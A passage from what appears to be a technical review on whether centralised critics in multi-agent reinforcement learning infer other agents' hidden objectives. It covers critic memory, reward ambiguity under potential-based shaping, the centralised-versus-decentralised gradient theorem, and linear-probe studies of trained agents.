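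If robot 1's return is 5 whichever type robot 2 has, the best estimate is always 5, and learning about the type doesn't improve the critic's estimate. The improvement can also be small when the returns differ only slightly. With returns of 6 and 4 instead of 10 and 0, using one move reduces the error by only 0.36, compared with 9 in the original example. Other sources of error could easily outweigh such a small reduction.

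Even an accurate value estimate may reveal little about the belief behind it. Suppose there are three types, which give robot 1 returns of 10, 5 and 0. An estimate of 5 could then mean that the middle type has probability 1, or that the two extreme types each have probability 0.5.

### Why memory matters

Iqbal and Sha's critic receives only the current observations and actions, so in the example its best estimate would never rise above 8, however long robot 2 had been driving towards red. In a real environment, robot 2's position can give some information about its past, because a robot close to red has probably been heading there, though that depends on where it started.

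The lack of memory causes a further problem, because critics usually learn from their own later estimates. Suppose robot 1's reward arrives after two moves, without discounting, and the critic can tell the first step from the second. At the second step, a critic without memory learns to output 8 if robot 2 moves towards red and 2 if it moves towards blue. After a first move towards red, the chance of another is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The average target for the first step is therefore

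$$0.68 \times 8 + 0.32 \times 2 \approx 6.1$$

The correct value is 8. A critic with a memory of both moves would output 9.41 or 5 at the second step, and its average target would be 8. So a memoryless critic trained in the usual way can fail to make full use of even a single move.

Old data can weaken the evidence too. Suppose half the steps in the replay buffer come from an earlier period when robot 2 moved at random. Across the whole buffer, a red-seeker moves towards red only 65% of the time, so one such move supports an estimate of 6.5 instead of 8.

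A recurrent network or a transformer that reads the whole history can accumulate evidence. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, tested whether value learning makes recurrent networks do this. They trained single agents to estimate action values and measured how much information the networks' memory carried about the correct Bayesian belief.

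In one task, an agent saw at the start of a maze whether the treasure lay up or down at the far end, and had to remember this while walking down a long corridor. The best networks' memory came to carry about 6.5 bits of information about the belief, close to the maximum of 6.67. Another task was more like inferring a hidden type. A hiker had to work out its random, unobserved compass direction from noisy altitude readings as it moved. Networks whose memory carried more information about the belief tended to earn more reward, with a correlation of about 0.6.

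Lambrechts and colleagues also added variables that did not affect reward. During training, information about these variables fell while information about the relevant ones rose, which fits the argument from the loss. Some information about the irrelevant variables remained, and with four of them in the maze, the memory still held more information about them than about the relevant ones, because there was more to know about them. Finding information in a network's memory therefore does not show that the network needs it.

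These results make it plausible that a recurrent critic would form an implicit belief about another agent's objective. They are not a direct test, because the tasks involved no other agents and the networks learned by Q-learning, without a separate actor. Lambrechts and colleagues expect similar results for actor-critic methods but leave testing this to future work.

### Memorising an objective instead of inferring it

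If robot 2 is frugal in every training episode, memory makes no difference to the critic, because MAAC's training can build the effects of that frugality into the weights of robot 2's own encoder, the network that produces its embedding. The critic's estimates would then be right from the first step, before robot 2 had done anything.

Researchers could detect this by giving robot 2 a different objective without retraining the critic. If the critic had memorised the old objective, its estimates would keep reflecting how a frugal robot behaves. If it could infer objectives, its estimates would adjust as robot 2 acted, provided the new objective resembled some from its training.

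MAAC's joint loss includes robot 2's rewards, so it trains the shared network with direct information about robot 2's objective, even though that objective may be hidden from robot 1's actor.

The two critics share their attention matrices, and robot 2's own return probably depends on its type. Training could therefore put information about the type into the shared layers to improve robot 2's estimates, even when robot 1's return is 5 whichever type robot 2 has. A researcher who found this information there could not conclude that robot 1's critic had inferred the type from its effects on robot 1. Separate critics, as in MADDPG, would make a cleaner test because each learns only from its own agent's reward.

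If robot 2's objective is redrawn for every episode and no input identifies it, the critic cannot simply memorise it. The shared network still trains on robot 2's rewards, but these come after the estimate and differ between episodes. To do better than the average over types, the critic has to use robot 2's behaviour.

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) shows how much variety in training opponents can matter. Its agents, sequence models that read the whole history of the game, played 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In half their training games they faced another learning agent, and in the other half a simple program that cooperated with randomly chosen probabilities. They were not told which kind of opponent they faced.

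Agents trained against the random programs learned to identify an opponent's strategy and adapt to it within a single game. In the mixed population, the learning agents learned to cooperate with each other, but they learned to defect when Weis and colleagues told them whom they were facing or when they trained only against another learning agent. Adaptation within a game is more direct evidence of inference than cooperation, which also depends on how the agents influence each other's learning.

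However, these agents inferred a strategy rather than an objective. Each random program consisted of five probabilities, one for the opening round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The programs had no rewards and so no objective to infer. The agents also trained without a centralised critic.

Missing memory and fixed objectives are limits of particular designs, so they don't show that critics in general can't form beliefs about objectives. A recurrent or transformer critic, trained with objectives that vary between episodes, would avoid both. In the red-seeker example, it should learn to output about 9.85 after three moves towards red. However, the two types in that example behave differently, and agents with different objectives sometimes behave the same way.

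### Different objectives with the same behaviour

Robot 1's critic cannot distinguish an eager robot from a frugal one, however long the history is, if the two behave identically in every training situation and affect robot 1's return in the same way.

This problem is well known from inverse reinforcement learning, the task of inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) identified as a key issue that many reward functions can make the same observed policy optimal. In the extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal.

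Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) had already described an important source of this ambiguity in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Choose any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state. Then change the reward to

$$R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + \gamma\, \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

This is called potential-based shaping. Over a whole episode, the discounted extra rewards are

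$$\left[\gamma \Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\right] + \gamma\left[\gamma \Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\right] + \dots = -\Phi(s_0)$$

Everything cancels except the potential of the starting state. (If episodes end, the potential of the final states must be zero.) The agent can't change where it started, so the same policies remain optimal. For example, a designer could use this method to add points when robot 2 approaches a charger and subtract points when it leaves. Robot 2 would have a quite different reward function but the same best behaviour. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, this is the only kind of change guaranteed to keep the same policies optimal without further assumptions about the environment.

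More data does not solve the problem. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) analyses what remains ambiguous even with unlimited data. It shows that anything computed from an ambiguous source is at least as ambiguous as the source, and this result applies to critics. If the environment and robot 1's policy and rewards are fixed, robot 1's expected return depends on robot 2 only through robot 2's behaviour. Robot 1's value estimates therefore can't distinguish between objectives that would make robot 2 behave the same way.

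Robot 2's own critic gives different estimates when trained on the shaped rewards, even though robot 2 behaves the same way, because shaping lowers robot 2's value in each state by that state's potential. This is another reason to distinguish between what a critic infers from another agent's behaviour and what it learns directly from that agent's rewards.

### Ambiguity with several agents

Shaping causes the same ambiguity in games. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains that shaping each agent's reward with potentials that depend only on the state leaves the set of equilibria unchanged. *ARMS* (2026) proves that in deterministic environments, if two reward functions rank every possible course of events in the same order, they lead to the same best responses to the other agents' fixed policies, and therefore to the same Nash equilibria.

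Some changes to agents' rewards do change their behaviour. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* points out that if each player in the prisoner's dilemma is rewarded with the sum of both players' payoffs, mutual cooperation becomes the only equilibrium.

Games also add their own ambiguity, because an observer may see only one of several equilibria. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2024) illustrates this with the stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag together or hunt hares separately, and both options are equilibria. An observer who sees them hunt stag can infer only that neither would gain by switching to hare alone, which puts two constraints on eight payoffs. One set of payoffs that fits the observation makes stag the better choice whatever the other hunter does, so hunting hares is no longer an equilibrium.

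Freihaut and Ramponi propose studying agents that get a bonus for acting somewhat randomly. They say this makes the equilibrium unique, but that is true only if the bonus is large enough. For example, if two players choose between the same two actions and each earn 1 point when their choices match, the game still has three equilibria when the weight on the bonus is below one half.

Randomness makes behaviour more informative, because the probabilities show how strongly an agent prefers one action to another. But there may be too few probabilities to determine the agent's payoffs. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. If the players have $m$ and $n$ actions, their behaviour in a one-shot game provides $m + n - 2$ equations. With three actions each, that is four equations for nine payoffs.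 The payoffs can be recovered uniquely only if a few parameters describe them and enough of the equations are independent. Otherwise, the method estimates the set of all payoffs that fit the behaviour.

Observing an agent with different partners can help identify its objective. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2025) considers agents that care about their own rewards and, to varying degrees, about those of others. An observer who sees only one group can recover an agent's own rewards only up to potential-based shaping, even when the observer knows how altruistic each agent is. Observing every agent in two groups can reduce the ambiguity to an added constant, if the partners behave differently enough. This suggests varying the combinations of agents a critic is trained with, as well as their objectives.

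The amount of data an observer needs depends heavily on how much the partners differ. Liu and Lin (2026) show in *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?* that a firm whose profit depends on a rival's action can look exactly like one whose profit does not. In a game with two states and two possible rival actions, recovering unrestricted payoffs up to a constant requires two different sets of rules for how actions change the state and at least three different rival policies.

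In principle, the rival policies can be almost identical, with probabilities such as 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502. But in the simplest case, a tenth of the variation requires about a hundred times as much data. Liu and Lin found this problem in records of US airline routes, where Southwest was active 95.4% of the time. Even the best-measured rival-dependent difference in payoffs had a range of plausible values about six times as wide as the range of observed behaviour. Agents whose policies barely vary by the end of training would pose a similar problem.

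This ambiguity doesn't necessarily make robot 1's critic less accurate. Skalse and colleagues note that ambiguity is harmless when all the reward functions that fit the data lead to the same result in the intended use. For example, in the near-red layout, the critic can estimate robot 1's return without distinguishing eager robots from frugal ones. But a critic trained only on that layout has no basis for predicting what a particular robot will do in the far-red layout.

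## Whether what the critic knows reaches the agents' policies

Suppose robot 1's critic encodes robot 2's objective, which it either received as an input or inferred. The system discards the critic after training, so this information matters only if it changed robot 1's actor.

*Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) compares centralised critics with decentralised ones, which receive only their own agent's observations and actions. It proves that both kinds give the actor the same gradient on average if they receive full histories and estimate returns accurately. Lyu and colleagues extended the analysis in 2024 to critics that receive the environment's state.

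### The averaging step

Let $h_i$ be everything agent $i$ has observed and done so far, and let $h$ be the histories of all the agents. The centralised critic estimates $Q_i(h, a)$. The decentralised critic estimates $\bar{Q}_i(h_i, a_i)$, which is the average of the centralised values over everything agent $i$ cannot observe:

$$\bar{Q}_i(h_i, a_i) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, Q_i(h, a) \mid h_i, a_i \right]$$

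Now take all the training steps on which the actor has the same history and chooses the same action. The factor $\nabla \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$ in the policy gradient is identical on all of them, because the actor's output depends only on its own history. Only the average of the critic's values over these steps affects the expected gradient, so

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)\, Q_i(h, a)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)\, \bar{Q}_i(h_i, a_i)\right]$$

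The right-hand side is the gradient from the decentralised critic, which averages over the other agents while it learns its values. With a centralised critic, the same averaging happens later, when the system updates the actor.

In the earlier example, robot 2 is equally likely to be a red-seeker or a blue-seeker, so going to the blue landmark earns robot 1 either 10 or 0. In this version, robot 1 has to choose before it sees robot 2 move, and it can also go to a charger, which always earns 6. Robot 1 currently picks each option half the time, and the system subtracts the policy's average value from each estimate, as MAAC does.

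| Critic | Value of blue | Value of charger | Policy's average | Advantage of blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised, robot 2 is a red-seeker | 10 | 6 | 8 | +2 |
| Centralised, robot 2 is a blue-seeker | 0 | 6 | 3 | −3 |
| Centralised, average over both types | 5 | 6 | 5.5 | −0.5 |
| Decentralised | 5 | 6 | 5.5 | −0.5 |

The centralised critic makes blue more likely in half of the episodes and less likely in the other half. The actor has the same input in both, so it cannot learn to choose blue only when robot 2 is a red-seeker. Blue is worth 5 on average, so the actor learns to go to the charger every time, which earns 6. An actor that also received robot 2's type as input could earn 8 on average.

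Robot 1's actor can do better if robot 1 can watch robot 2 first. As before, one move by robot 2 towards red raises the average value of blue to 8, so an actor that remembers this move can learn to go to blue. The actor has to get this evidence from its own observations, and an accurate decentralised critic would give it the same average gradient as the centralised critic.

### Good play without a represented belief

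When robot 1 cannot observe robot 2's objective, its best response requires averaging over the possible objectives, even if the critic knows the actual one. For a single choice, the best response is the action with the highest average return, with each possible objective weighted by its probability given what robot 1 has observed. A decentralised critic learns this average, and a centralised critic passes it on to the actor.

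In the example, the best response before robot 2 has moved is to go to the charger. An actor can do this with a fixed rule that does not depend on robot 2. If 70% of robots were red-seekers, blue would be worth 7, and the best fixed rule would be to go to blue. Training would produce the right rule in each case, because the share of red-seekers affects the average return. The trained actor need not represent that share or the two types.

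When an agent has seen robot 2 make one move, its best policy is to go to blue if that move was towards red and to the charger otherwise. A Bayesian reasoner would follow this policy, but a simple mapping from observation to action can also produce it. Good play, including AA-MAMORL's high scores, is therefore weak evidence that an agent represents a belief.

Nor does an accurate centralised critic guarantee good play. Lyu and colleagues show this with the Climb Game, in which two agents each choose one of three actions and share the reward:

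| | Agent 1 picks A | Agent 1 picks B | Agent 1 picks C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 2 picks A | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Agent 2 picks B | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Agent 2 picks C | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Average if agent 2 picks at random | −6.3 | −7.7 | 3.7 |

A centralised critic can learn that the pair (A, A) is worth 11. But while agent 2 still picks at random, A earns agent 1 an average of −6.3, so training moves agent 1 towards C. Agent 2 also moves towards C, which makes A less likely to earn the 11. In experiments with 50 runs per method, both kinds of critic led the agents to (C, C), worth 5, while a single controller that chose both actions learned to choose (A, A). Lyu and colleagues write that training with a centralised critic "does not produce policies that exploit centralized knowledge".

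### Noisier updates

The two kinds of critic give the same gradient on average, but individual updates differ. In the robot example, the centralised critic's value for blue is sometimes 10 and sometimes 0, so its variance is 25, while the decentralised critic's value is always 5. Subtracting the policy's average from the centralised critic's values gives advantages of +2 and −3, which reduces the variance to 6.25.

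Lyu and colleagues prove that the gradient from an accurate centralised critic always has at least as much variance as the gradient from an accurate decentralised one. Up to a constant, the extra variance is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}\left(Q_i(h, a) \mid h_i, a_i\right)\, \left\|\nabla \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)\right\|^2\right]$$

It is large when an agent's return depends heavily on things the agent cannot observe, such as another agent's objective. Three of their small examples show where it comes from:

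| Example | Values from the better-informed critic | Value from a critic with only the actor's information |
|---|---|---|
| One agent picks cereal, and the other picks milk or vodka at random | 3 or 0 | 1.5 |
| Each agent has to guess what the other one observed | 10, 0 or −10 | 0 |
| A barista serves tea without knowing whether the client prefers tea or coffee | 1 or −1 | 0 |

The variance comes from the other agent's action in the cereal example and from that agent's observation in the guessing game. The barista example is the closest to a hidden objective, although it has only one learning agent. A critic that knows the client's preference gives a different value for each client, but the barista's actor can learn only that serving tea is worth 0 on average.

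### Bias from critics that see only the state

The equal-gradient result requires the critic to receive the actor's history. Many centralised critics instead receive the current state, which describes the environment accurately but does not include what the agents have found out about it.

Lyu and colleagues use Dec-Tiger, a standard test, to illustrate the problem. Two agents stand before two doors, one of which hides a tiger. If they listen, the team loses 2 points and each agent gets a hint that is right 85% of the time. If both agents open the safe door, they gain 20 points. They lose 50 if both open the tiger's door and 100 if they open different doors.

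Suppose both agents' policies are to listen twice and then open the door that seems safer. If both have heard the tiger on the left twice, they are almost certain to open the safe door. Listening once more before opening it has a value of about 18; the paper's figure of 19.93 omits the penalty for the extra listening. A critic conditioned only on the tiger's location must assign listening the same value, −18.175, for all histories. Because this value cannot rise as the agents gather evidence, the critic gives them no reason to gather any.

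The same problem would arise with hidden objectives. If robot 1's critic received robot 2's objective and all agents' positions, but no record of what robot 1 had seen, it would give the same value whether robot 1 had watched robot 2 for ten steps or had just arrived. The critic could therefore fail to reward robot 1 for waiting to see what robot 2 does, even though robot 1's actor could learn about robot 2's objective that way.

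The bias is small when the latest observation contains nearly everything an agent needs. Lyu and colleagues say this is why MADDPG's critics are not biased in the particle games.

For an unfamiliar task, they advise giving the critic both the histories and the state. The averaging step then works again, so the expected gradient is correct. This critic has the highest gradient variance in theory, but it often performs best in practice because its values are easier to learn.

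### Benchmark comparisons

Lyu and colleagues compared critics that receive histories on a range of cooperative tasks, usually with 20 runs per method:

| Task | Centralised compared with decentralised critic |
|---|---|
| Dec-Tiger | Worse |
| Cleaner: two agents cover a maze with two paths | Worse: both agents took the longer path |
| Find Treasure, Cross and Antipodal: navigation | Less reliable: some runs struggled to reach the best solution |
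| Capture Target: agents catch a moving target together | Fell behind as the grid grew to 12 × 12 |
| Move Box: agents push a box to a near target (+10) or a far one (+100) | Same: both settled for +10 |
| Go Together, Merge, Predator and Prey, Small Box Pushing, StarCraft battles | Similar |

In Dec-Tiger, the agents trained with a centralised critic stopped listening and opened an agreed door at once. This avoids the penalty of 100 for opening different doors but earns −15 on average. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to the noisier gradient, which kept the policies changing and made it hard for the agents to coordinate on anything riskier. The Capture Target result fits this explanation, because what the other agent might have observed varies more on a larger grid.

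Critics that see only the state had mixed results. They did best in most of the StarCraft battles, where distant units rarely affect an agent's decisions. In Move Box, agents trained with such a critic reached the far target, and Lyu and colleagues suggest that the critic's bias may have helped them escape the poorer solution. Critics that see both histories and state had a clear advantage in Predator and Prey, especially late in training.

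Amato describes a similar pattern for MAPPO and for IPPO, a version in which each agent's value estimate uses only its own history. The two typically perform about equally well on standard benchmarks. A version of MAPPO could beat both when researchers hand-picked the relevant information for the critic, so giving the critic more information is not always better.

Every task Lyu and colleagues used has a shared reward, so none tests what an actor can learn from a critic about another agent's private objective.

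### Separate rewards, old data and continuous actions

The theorem assumes a shared reward, data from the current policies and fully trained critics. The 2021 proof also cuts histories to a fixed length, but the 2024 version does not. MADDPG and MAAC do not meet all these conditions, but much of the argument still applies to them.

The averaging step does not need a shared reward. The algebra is the same if $Q_i$ is the expected return from agent $i$'s own rewards, so a centralised critic still trains each actor on an average over what that actor cannot observe. However, the guarantee that training converges to a local optimum no longer holds, because the agents are not all optimising the same objective, and those with conflicting rewards can keep undoing one another's progress.

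The step also works for MADDPG's deterministic actors, which learn from the slope of the critic's estimate instead of its value. Suppose robot 1 picks a number $a$, and its return is $-(a - 1)^2$ or $-(a + 1)^2$, depending on robot 2's type. At $a = 0.5$, the slopes are 1 and −3. If the types are equally likely, the average slope is −1, which is also the slope of the average return. Robot 1 therefore learns to pick 0, although 0 is not the best choice for either type. In practice, a trained critic can have accurate values but inaccurate slopes, which would affect MADDPG in particular.

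The equality does not hold when critics learn from a replay buffer. Suppose robot 1 earns 10 points for going to blue if robot 2 goes to red, and nothing otherwise. Robot 2 used to go to red 20% of the time and now goes there 80% of the time, and the buffer contains equal amounts of data from both periods. A decentralised critic trained on this buffer learns that blue is worth 5, but the correct value is now 8.

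A centralised critic learns the values 10 and 0 separately, and both are still correct. MAAC samples fresh actions, so its actor receives the correct average of 8, while MADDPG's actor receives 5 because the method uses stored actions. A centralised critic can therefore have an advantage when it learns from old data, but this depends on how the method updates the actors. Even MAAC takes its observations from the buffer, and these may no longer be typical.

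### Why the extra information can still help

The strict theorem also leaves out how hard it is to train an accurate critic. In the cereal example, a centralised critic can learn the value of each combination from a few samples, because the same combination always earns the same reward. A decentralised critic is trained on rewards for cereal that are sometimes 3 and sometimes 0, so it needs many samples to estimate the average. That average also changes when the other agent's policy changes, while the centralised critic's values for this one-step game remain correct.

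Lyu and colleagues accept this point and describe the choice as a trade-off. In practice, decentralised critics give steadier updates, but centralised critics tend to estimate values more accurately, which helps explain why they can do so well in experiments. In Rover-Tower, for instance, MAAC did well and DDPG, whose critics were decentralised, failed. This result does not contradict the theorem, because both methods used replay buffers and neither had fully trained critics from the start.

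The trade-off follows from the law of total variance. If $z$ is the extra information that the critic receives, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(G \mid h_i, a_i) = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}(G \mid h_i, a_i, z)\right] + \mathrm{Var}\left(\mathbb{E}\left[G \mid h_i, a_i, z\right]\right)$$

where the outer average and variance are over $z$, given $h_i$ and $a_i$. The first term on the right is noise in the returns from which the critic learns. The second is variation in the values that the critic passes to the actor. In the robot example, the total for blue is 25. Without robot 2's type, all of it makes the critic's task harder. With the type, the critic's task has no noise, and all of the variation appears in the actor's updates.

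Recent theory on single agents describes the benefits more precisely for critics with privileged information, meaning information that the actor lacks. In *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms*, Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan (2025) derived upper bounds on the error of two critics after a given amount of training. One receives only the agent's memory, and the other also receives the true state.

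Both limits include terms for unfinished training, the critic's limited flexibility, and differences between the situations it samples. The training term halves with every sixteenfold increase in the number of updates. Only the limit for the critic without the state includes a term for aliasing, an error that more training does not remove. Aliasing occurs when the agent's memory is the same after two histories that support different beliefs about the state.

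The memoryless critic in the earlier red-seeker example has this problem. It learned a value of about 6.1 after a first move towards red, when the correct value was 8. A critic that also received robot 2's type would learn 10 for red-seekers and 0 for blue-seekers. Since 80% of the episodes that start with a move towards red involve red-seekers, the actor would learn from the correct average of 8, though it still would not learn robot 2's type.

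The privileged critic can also produce advantages that the actor cannot fit. In the table above, the actor has to fit +2 and −3 with a single response to the same input, and the best it can do is −0.5. Lambrechts and colleagues' upper bound on the policy's error includes a term for this mismatch, and that term can be larger with a privileged critic. Their analysis assumes a linear critic and a fixed rule for updating the agent's memory, so it is only a rough guide to deep networks with several learning agents.

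*Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (Ebi, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) shows that the critic can receive any signal that depends on the state, instead of the whole state, and the expected gradient remains correct as long as the critic also has the actor's history. If we treat robot 2's objective as part of the state, this result covers a critic that receives the objective as an input. The signal mainly affects the variance of the value estimates, not which policies are optimal. In the paper's experiments, well-chosen signals worked as well as or better than the full state.

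Ebi and colleagues also propose ways to measure how useful a signal is, one of which checks whether it improves the critic's predictions of value. A similar check could show whether the preference inputs make AA-MAMORL's critic more accurate, but not whether the actors have learned anything about the other agents' preferences.

The theory is less developed for what networks learn to represent. *Reinformed Dreamer* (2026) uses privileged information to train a world model, a network that predicts how the environment will change. The paper notes that using such information in world models and representation learning still lacks a detailed theoretical justification.

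## What has been found inside trained networks

Researchers can use a probe to examine more directly what a network represents. They run the trained network, record its internal activations, and train a small classifier, the probe, to predict something from them, such as where another agent is going. Training the probe doesn't change the network. If the probe does well on new episodes, the activations contain that information.

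Most probes are linear, so they can only compute a weighted sum of the activations. A more powerful probe might compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the activations. In *Emergent World Beliefs*, Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on simulated poker games and probed it for the rank of a player's hand. A linear probe was correct about 80% of the time, and a small neural network about 98%. Some of that difference could come from computation in the second probe rather than in the transformer.

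Even a linear probe needs baselines. Comparing it with a probe of the raw input shows whether the network has made the information easier to extract, and comparing it with a probe of a network with random weights shows whether training contributed. Neither comparison shows that the network uses the information. To test that, researchers have to change the activations and measure the effect on the output.

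### The landmark another agent will reach

In *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* (2018), Matiisen, Labash and colleagues probed actors trained with MADDPG on cooperative navigation, with three agents and three landmarks. After 100,000 training episodes, they ran 4,000 more and recorded each actor's observations, actions and hidden layers. They trained a separate linear probe for each of the 25 time steps in an episode to predict which landmark each agent would be covering at the end. They kept a quarter of the episodes for testing.

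The probes predicted another agent's final landmark with 50–70% accuracy when given the activations of an actor's first hidden layer, compared with 33% for guessing. They were less accurate when given the observation or the second hidden layer, and no better than chance when given the actor's output. Matiisen and colleagues conclude that the actors learn to make information about the other agents' intentions more explicit.

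These figures come from modified training, because standard MADDPG produced agents that favoured particular landmarks. In one run, agent 3 took landmark 3 in 99% of the episodes in which the team covered all three. A probe could predict agent 3's landmark almost perfectly by always giving that answer, without using the activations. Matiisen and colleagues therefore shuffled the order of the agents before each training episode, so that an actor could not associate a fixed position in its observation with a fixed behaviour.

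The shuffled result is evidence that the hidden layer carries information about intentions, but the actors may not have inferred much from behaviour. They had no memory, and their observations included the other agents' positions but not their velocities. The probes beat chance at the first time step, before any agent had moved. An agent that starts next to a landmark will often end up there, so the most likely clue to its intention is its starting position, which is already in the observation.

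It is also unclear how much of the improvement over the raw observation came from training. A linear probe cannot compute an agent's distance to a landmark from coordinates, but a hidden layer of 128 units with random weights might already make distances easier to extract. Matiisen and colleagues report no test of an untrained network. A comparison with a simple rule that guesses the nearest landmark would also have been useful.

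All the agents in this game share one fixed objective, so the probes can't show whether a network represents another agent's reward function. The probes also tested the actors, not the centralised critics used to train them.

### Habits learned from familiar partners

The agents' preferences for particular landmarks caused problems when their partners changed. Matiisen and colleagues put one trained agent with two agents that always went to fixed landmarks, leaving one landmark free. They called the two fixed agents "Sheldon" agents because each had its own spot. The table shows how often the team covered all three landmarks in one training run. The figures in brackets show how often the trained agent took the free landmark when playing with its usual partners, counting only successful episodes.

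| | Landmark 1 free | Landmark 2 free | Landmark 3 free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 65% (74%) | 42% (25%) | 3% (1%) |
| Agent 2 | 28% (25%) | 75% (75%) | 2% (0%) |
| Agent 3 | 5% (1%) | 2% (0%) | 78% (99%) |

When agents played with their usual partners, the team succeeded 48% of the time. With fixed partners, agents often beat that rate when their favourite landmark was free, but almost always failed when the free landmark was the one they normally avoided. They had adapted to one another during training, a problem known as co-adaptation. An agent that could work out where the others were going, and act on it, would have gone to the free landmark.

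Shuffling the agents' order largely closed the gap between success rates with trained partners and with fixed ones. Training several alternative policies for each agent, a remedy Lowe and colleagues had proposed, raised scores with trained partners but did not close the gap.

Co-adaptation can also affect a centralised critic, which could memorise one agent's habit just as it could memorise a fixed objective. Its estimates would then become inaccurate as soon as that agent was replaced.

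### What a partner sees and how fast it works

Labash, Aru and colleagues (2020), in *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, based a task on experiments with chimpanzees. A subordinate agent earned 1,000 points for eating food that a dominant agent could not see, and lost 1,000 for eating food that the dominant agent could see. The dominant agent did not learn. The best version of the subordinate, whose observations and movements were relative to its own position and direction, took the food in 93% of the cases where it should and left it in 99% of the cases where it shouldn't.

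Labash and colleagues trained linear probes on every layer, including the raw input, to predict whether the dominant agent could see the food. In three of the four versions they tested, the probes could do this reliably, and accuracy rose through the network before falling slightly near the output. The network estimated action values, so it was closer to a critic than Matiisen and colleagues' actors were. The probe results fit the argument from the loss, because the value of the food depended entirely on whether the dominant agent could see it. But whether it could see the food follows from the dominant agent's position, the direction it is facing and the food's position, so the network had to combine several observations but did not have to infer a goal.

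In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) trained a recurrent network to play a cooking game in which two agents prepare ingredients and serve soup. The network trained only on the reward for soup. Each episode brought a new partner, which might be quick at one job and slow at the other. The network never received these speeds as inputs, but it could assign its partner a job.

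Linear probes of the agent's memory did no better than probes of random numbers at the start of an episode, but they became more accurate as the agent spent time with its partner. The agent also tended to give partners the job they were faster at, including partners with speeds it hadn't met in training. When Mon-Williams and colleagues swapped the partner halfway through an episode for one with the opposite strengths, soup production dropped and then recovered.

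Mon-Williams and colleagues also trained agents that could not direct their partners. Probes recovered much less about the partner's speeds from these agents, even though they had trained with the same variety of partners. The researchers conclude that partner modelling emerges when agents can influence what their partners do. Knowing a partner's speeds is more useful to an agent that assigns the jobs. Such an agent may also get better evidence of those speeds, because it can try its partner at both jobs.

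Probes worked even better on agents trained with a single, unchanging partner than on agents that could not direct their partners. Training with one partner does not reward a network for telling partners apart, so some of the decodable information was probably a by-product of memory, since a slow partner produces a different sequence of observations from a fast one. Probing an untrained recurrent network could reveal this, which the random-number comparison could not.

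The probes also had an easier task than the agents. Mon-Williams and colleagues split the test data by random seed, so the same combination of speeds could appear in both a probe's training set and its test set. A probe could therefore reach high accuracy without working for a new kind of partner.

Still, this study comes closer to inference than the landmark study. The speeds varied between episodes, appeared in none of the inputs, and could be learned only from experience. However, they were abilities, not objectives. Every partner wanted the same soup, and the learning agent chose which job the partner pursued.

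### Goals in a record of behaviour

In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) recorded agents that had to visit coloured locations in a certain order while ignoring other colours and avoiding walls. They then trained sequence models on these records to predict each agent's next action and observation. The records did not include rewards, tasks or subgoals.

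In a grid world, linear probes of a six-layer transformer could identify the agent's current subgoal. The probability they gave to the correct subgoal rose as the agent's movements provided more evidence. Probe accuracy also increased from the early layers to the middle ones. This is good evidence that a network can infer an unlabelled intention from behaviour.

Kobayashi and colleagues also tested whether they could control the model by changing its activations. For each subgoal, they trained a small linear controller that altered the activations at one layer and left the rest of the model unchanged. Switching these controllers on in the right order made the model complete longer tasks that combined subgoals in new ways. Control worked best in the middle of the network, even though probes could still read the subgoal near the end.

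The controllers were trained separately with subgoal labels, so their success does not show that the model normally used the exact information the probes found. Unlike a critic, these models also had to predict actions, so training directly rewarded them for working out where an agent was going.

### Predictions that change a driving plan

In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether driving networks use their predictions about other vehicles. They studied one network trained by reinforcement learning and two trained on recorded driving. Linear probes predicted which of 64 squares around the car a nearby vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later. Probes of the networks' internal layers did better than probes of the raw input, mainly for simple movements such as driving straight ahead.

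They then added, to one vehicle's activations in an early layer, the direction that their probe associated with a different future position. A second probe, on a later layer, read out the car's own plan. The plan changed in 37 of 58 cases for the reinforcement learning network, and in 36 of 59 and 40 of 64 cases for the other two. In some cases, the researchers moved another vehicle's predicted position into the car's path, and the plan shifted to avoid it. In others, correcting a wrong prediction led to a safer plan.

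This is stronger evidence of use than decoding alone, although the outcome measured was a decoded plan, not actual driving. It would be useful to know how often a random change of the same size has a similar effect. In the same study, the probes predicted well on average, but before simulated collisions their signal for the area around the car became strong only in the last second, too late to avoid the crash.

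A future position is also weaker evidence of an agent's objective than a landmark is, because drivers with different aims may follow the same path for a few seconds.

### Opponents with different payoffs

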